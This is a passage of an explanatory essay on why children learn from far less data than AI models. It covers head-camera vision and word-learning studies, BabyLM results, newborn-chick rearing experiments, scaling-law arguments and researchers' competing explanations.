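This assumes two million nerve fibres, each carrying one byte a second. In slides from 2024, LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre, which makes the total ten times larger. The LessWrong post corrects that higher estimate, using measurements on guinea pigs that suggest about ten bits per fibre and counting the two eyes as 1.2 because they see mostly the same scene. That gives 1.5 million bytes a second, or about 86 trillion bytes by the age of four, close to LeCun's lower figure. Forty trillion tokens, at two bytes each, take up 80 trillion bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received about as much data through the eyes as the largest of these models received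 as text.

Redundancy makes the comparison much less certain. The post estimates that the eyes deliver 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, and that 40 trillion tokens contain only 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits after allowing for the predictability of English. By these estimates, the child receives 15 times as much information as the text contains. But the estimate for the eyes does not allow for repetition over longer periods, such as looking at the same kitchen every morning for years. Nobody knows how much of the visual signal is new, but if it were only one percent, the text would contain almost seven times as much information as the child's visual experience.

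Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied to the post with a different objection. People who are blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Byrnes takes this as evidence that abundant sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence. He adds that leading models also learn from images, so counting only their text understates how much data they get. His argument is strong for language and reasoning, but it bears less on how a sighted child learns to see, which researchers can study directly with head cameras.

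### Seeing through a child's head camera

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used video from three children who wore head-mounted cameras, usually for one or two hours a week. Recording began when the children were six to eight months old and ended when they were between two and two and a half years old. It produced 194 hours of video for child S, 141 for child A and 137 for child Y. Orhan and Lake sampled five frames per second and trained separate networks on each child's video.

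DINO worked best of the three label-free methods they tried. They froze the trained networks and tested them on nine tasks, including naming objects, recognising places and outlining things in a scene. Each task added at most one trainable layer. The scores below are averages, shown as a percentage of the score the same network design achieved when DINO trained it on all of ImageNet without labels.

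| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |
| Child Y | 64.5 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| Child A | 66.5 |
| Child S | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| All three children | 70.2 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |

Child S's recordings contain about 3.5 million frames, and a tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs. Training on either set gave the same score, so each photograph was as useful as about 27 frames. Some of that difference comes from the tests, several of which use the kind of pictures found in ImageNet. But much of it must come from repetition, since a child sees far fewer different things in 194 hours than appear in 128,000 photographs.

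The networks' consistent weakness was that they paid more attention to the background, and less to the foreground object, than networks trained on ImageNet did. Orhan and Lake also trained a second kind of network to complete half-hidden pictures. It continued the colour, texture and rough outline of an object but could not draw plausible legs on a dog.

This is still a good result for so little data, because 194 hours is only about 1.2 percent of the time a four-year-old has been awake. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic test would need about a hundred times more video. Their networks do worse than networks trained on ImageNet, but nobody has shown that they would do worse than a child with the same amount of visual experience.

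Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to movement in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*. They trained video networks on one child's recordings and found that the networks could then learn to recognise actions from a small number of labelled examples. Performance improved steadily with the amount of video.

### Attaching words to what the child sees

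Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake tested something close to Hinton's story about cows and sheep in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They began with a vision network trained without labels on child S's recordings. They then used contrastive learning on 61 hours of the recordings to match each frame with what somebody was saying at that moment, without telling the network which word went with which object.

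In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to pick the matching picture from four. It was right about 62 percent of the time on frames from the same child's life and about 35 percent on photographs of objects against a white background, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So a network can learn some words from a tiny part of one childhood, but it has trouble recognising the same kinds of things in pictures unlike those it learned from.

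A larger study by Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), *EgoBabyVLM*, was less encouraging. They trained two kinds of network on BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children aged between six months and two and a half years. One kind was contrastive, like CLIP, and the other learned to produce the words that went with an image. The researchers also trained both kinds on similar amounts of data from adults' head cameras, instructional videos and captioned photographs.

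They also measured how well the words in each collection matched the pictures. A trained CLIP network scored each pair, and they compared the scores of the true pairs with those of randomly shuffled ones. The alignment is 0 if the true pairs match no better than random ones and 1 if the two sets of scores do not overlap. The last two columns show accuracy on roughly 3,700 questions about words and simple sentences, where guessing gives 50 percent.

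| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive network | Word-producing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Both networks scored close to chance with the children's recordings. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the weak match between what a child hears and sees. For example, a parent may say "shall we go to the park?" while wiping a table. To test this explanation, the researchers shuffled the captions of the photographs. The contrastive network scored 65.9 percent with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6 percent with half, 61.2 percent with three quarters, and 48.8 percent with all of them.

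These results show that alignment matters, but also that a contrastive network can tolerate many wrong captions. Even with three in four captions shuffled, the network learned more from the photographs than from BabyView. Either the speech around children matches what they see even less well than the shuffled captions matched the photographs, or the pictures are part of the problem. Head-camera frames are often blurred and repeatedly show the same few rooms. The experiment varied the captions but not the photographs, so it cannot separate these explanations.

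The result is also consistent with the earlier success with child S. That network did well mainly on frames from the child's own surroundings, with a small set of words. The BabyView test uses a much larger vocabulary and new pictures, including cartoons, so it is more like the earlier network's test on clean photographs, where that network did only slightly better than chance.

### Language from 100 million words

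BabyLM tests how much language a model can learn from text alone. Entrants train their models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers provide text that includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories, but entrants may choose their own. Since 2025, entrants may train a model on no more than ten times its word limit in total, counting repetitions. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that earlier models improved with more computation, and that children do not learn by reading every sentence hundreds of times.

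These models do best at grammar. One test, BLiMP, presents pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here" and checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They did worse than both the Llama model and people on a set of tasks that test understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

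The winners of the 2025 round on language tasks changed how a model learns from hidden words. In the 10-million-word track, Edman and Fraser's model scored 58.3. It hid the words it was worst at predicting, so that it trained more on them. The winner of the 100-million-word track, a diffusion model, scored 58.4. It learned to restore text with a varying share of the words missing. The organisers also retrained the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which combines filling in missing words with predicting the next one. It scored up to 63.0 with 100 million words, higher than any new entry in that track, and 57.3 with 10 million.

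The latest round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. The model that Edman and Fraser (2026) describe in *Qwenfant* ranked first in this track when they submitted it, with an average of 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. On the tasks announced in advance, their improvements raised the average from 38.9 to 50.2. About six of those 11 points came from joining short pieces of text into longer passages, since a model learns little from a training example that consists only of "Right." Most of the rest came from having another language model shorten and translate the English passages.

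That second step complicates the comparison with children, because the helper, Qwen2.5, had learned from far more than 100 million words. The rules allow this as long as the text it writes counts towards the limit. The organisers compare such helpers to parents, which is reasonable up to a point, since parents are also experienced speakers who simplify what they say, but no parent rewrites all the language a child encounters as concise paragraphs in three languages.

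Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University that designed and ran its own experiments, produced the leading public entry in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how the system added short restatements of passages to the training text. It later hid more of the nearby words that gave an answer away. Suppose a character in a story puts a key in a drawer and then moves it to a box. A model that has learned only that keys go with drawers will predict that the key is in the drawer, so the training has to make earlier sentences useful for the prediction.

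The winning score was 42.25, an average over seven language tests and two tests of resemblance to human behaviour, such as whether people read more slowly at words the model rates as improbable. The two Qiushi models and their eight leading rivals scored between 67 and 73 percent on grammar, but only between 36 and 41 percent on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5. Models trained on ten times as much text have a similar weakness. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its model had the highest score in their track on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, with 59.5 percent, where guessing gives 50.

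Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first round that a model can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns. The later rounds support this for grammar, but they also show that 100 million words are not enough for some other abilities. The organisers found that their models could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 can, and cite evidence that the necessary mechanisms appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Another study at the 2025 workshop found that models of this size are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

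### Chicks that have seen only one object

All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows everything a child has seen and heard. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this problem by raising newly hatched chicks in chambers where almost everything they see is on screens. A chick becomes attached to the first object it sees and stays close to it. After about a week, the researchers show the familiar object on one screen, from a new angle, and an unfamiliar object on another. If the chick spends more time near the familiar object, it must have recognised it.

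In one such experiment, most chicks that had seen a single object from only a narrow range of angles still recognised it from others. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), Lee, Gujarathi and Wood gave convolutional networks the same experience. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an artificial animal would see as it moved around, and trained the networks on those images. The networks solved the same recognition task as the chicks.

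Pandey, Wood and Wood repeated this with transformers in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). The transformers learned without labels, by giving similar representations to views that came close together in time, and they too recognised the object from new angles. On this task, neither kind of network needed more visual experience than a chick, even though transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and might be expected to need more data. The networks did have one advantage, because the researchers read out their answers with a simple classifier trained on labelled views, whereas the chicks had to respond without any labels.

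Garimella, Pak and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (2024). They raised chicks with one object in front of one background, then tested them with new backgrounds and angles. They also raised artificial chicks, controlled by a variety of learning algorithms, in a virtual copy of the chamber. Every real chick recognised the object, but none of the artificial ones did, because they had learned the object and its background as a single pattern.

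Orhan and Lake's networks had the same weakness after learning from children's videos, though more varied video might have fixed it. In the chick experiment, the animals saw no more variety than the machines did, so a shortage of data cannot explain the machines' failure. The chicks must either have had a better way of learning what an object is or have hatched with some of that knowledge, but the experiment cannot show which.

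### Is the comparison unfair?

According to the LessWrong post, most of the apparent gap comes from comparing a person who already knows a great deal with a network that starts from nothing. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after some 17 years of seeing, moving and watching traffic. In an experiment cited in the post, Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that, for example, ladders no longer looked like ladders. Players then took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. Hinton made the same objection when he criticised comparisons between an untrained network and an MIT undergraduate.

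Byrnes agrees that the driving hours alone are misleading. But he replies that even in a fair test, no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it instead of the far more laborious methods of Waymo and Tesla. The post's author answers that such a network might be too large for a car's computer. He gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

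Neither side has an experiment that settles the question. But an unfair comparison cannot explain all of the language gap, because a BabyLM model and a baby both start without knowing any words, and the child learns far more from the same number of words. The child also has its other senses and whatever it inherited, so the question is which of these makes the difference.

### Size and extra computation

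The post's next explanation is that the brain is very large. It has about 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks generally need less data to reach a given error. The researchers behind Chinchilla described this relationship with a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Adding weights shrinks the second term but not the third, which depends only on the data. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, a network of unlimited size trained on 100 million tokens would match a network with a billion weights trained on about 150 million. Size would then explain a factor of 1.5 in a gap of thousands. The formula comes from networks trained on far more text, with each text used only once, so it may not hold for a brain. But it gives little support to the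 idea that current networks would learn from as little data as children do if they were bigger.

Extra computation can help more, because it lets a network learn more from each example. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM as a test because the competition limits the number of words but not the amount of computation.

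The post describes two recent methods that go further. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) finds pairs of related documents in a collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to produce more text. Networks trained this way improved at question answering by up to about 60 percent as much as they would have with 20 times as much real text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trains a network on grids of cells that change according to hidden rules. After training on 160 million tokens of these patterns, which contain no language, the network learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This resembles innate structure, because the network has a general ability to find rules before it is trained on any text.

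Planning is another way to use computation. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly in games that require long exploration for a rare reward. In *Private Eye* it scored 100 points, against about 70,000 for a person.

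Byrnes does not think such methods make a program's learning any more comparable to a person's. A person who replays a chess game in their head takes in nothing new while doing so, so rehearsal takes time away from new experience. If a program plays a game for two hours and then rehearses it for the equivalent of several years, he would count the years of rehearsal as learning time. This matters less to a company that has run out of text and has spare computers. But Byrnes is right that it matters for explaining how a child learns so much, because a child has to fit any rehearsal into the day.

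### Teaching, choosing and using several senses

Ganguli thinks people learn efficiently partly because of how they teach one another. He asks the reader to imagine raising a child the way developers pretrain a language model, by reading out random sentences from the internet and revealing the next word. A child taught this way would not learn much. Parents and schools instead put material in a sensible order, children choose what to investigate, and each generation passes on what it found most useful.

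The evidence for ordering the material is weak so far. Ordering was the most popular approach in the 2025 round of BabyLM, as in earlier rounds, but the best models came from changes to the objective or the design. According to the LessWrong post, children probably do not follow much of a curriculum either, since they pick up most of what they know without one. Ganguli's idea of teaching also includes correcting a particular learner's mistakes, which a fixed order of texts cannot do, so these points do not refute him. BabyLM has tested feedback to a learner too. In 2025 a larger model scored stories that a small model had completed, and the small model learned from the scores. The small model won its track, but its 54.4 on language tasks was well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT achieved from plain text.

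The effect of choosing what to look at is harder to test with recordings. A network trained on head-camera video cannot choose where to look, though it benefits from the child's choices because the camera points where the child turned. If those choices made the video especially useful, children's recordings should be better training data than adults'. In Orhan and Lake's comparison, 200 hours from adults gave about the same result as the recordings of children A and Y. A child may still gain by choosing for itself, based on what it does not yet understand. Lin and colleagues add that infants can follow a speaker's gaze and pointing to find out what a word refers to, information that their networks did not use.

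Combining the senses has also helped less than one might expect. When Lin and colleagues trained networks on images and words together, the parts that handled each separately usually got no better, and often got worse. BabyLM had a track for images with text, but no entry beat the organisers' own models, and the track has since been merged into the others. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held entrants back. These are failures of current methods, and touch and hearing may still help a child learn. But together with what Byrnes says about deafblind people, these failures make it unlikely that having more senses fully explains how children learn from so little data.

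### Does the brain have a better algorithm?

The remaining explanations are a better way of learning and a better starting point. Byrnes believes researchers have yet to discover the brain's main learning method, and that it would need little computation. He guesses a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level general intelligence. The post's author expects the missing parts to be variations on known ones, such as learned models of the world and better use of memory. He thinks training would take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best gaming card provides. He also points out that none of the biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation has matched it on large networks, which agrees with Hinton's experience.

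Ganguli suggests that the main parts of the vertebrate brain, which have stayed the same for about 500 million years, each learn in their own way, some with labels, some without and some from rewards. A transformer is more uniform, and developers train all of it at once. On this view, the learning algorithm is hard to separate from the innate structure, because evolution shaped both. Zador holds a stronger version of this view, that the genome supplies most of what an animal needs.

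The chick experiments favour explanations of this kind, because they hold visual experience constant and a difference remains. But chicks can walk within hours of hatching, and human infants may depend more on learning.

Lin and colleagues have set up a competition that could provide similar evidence for children. Entrants may train only on BabyView, even for a network's starting weights, and the test is how well the network connects words with pictures. A method that does this well would show that the recordings contain enough information and that earlier methods failed to extract it. If no method succeeds, there may still be too little data, since the 863 hours come from 31 children and total about 5 percent of the time that one child has been awake by the age of four.
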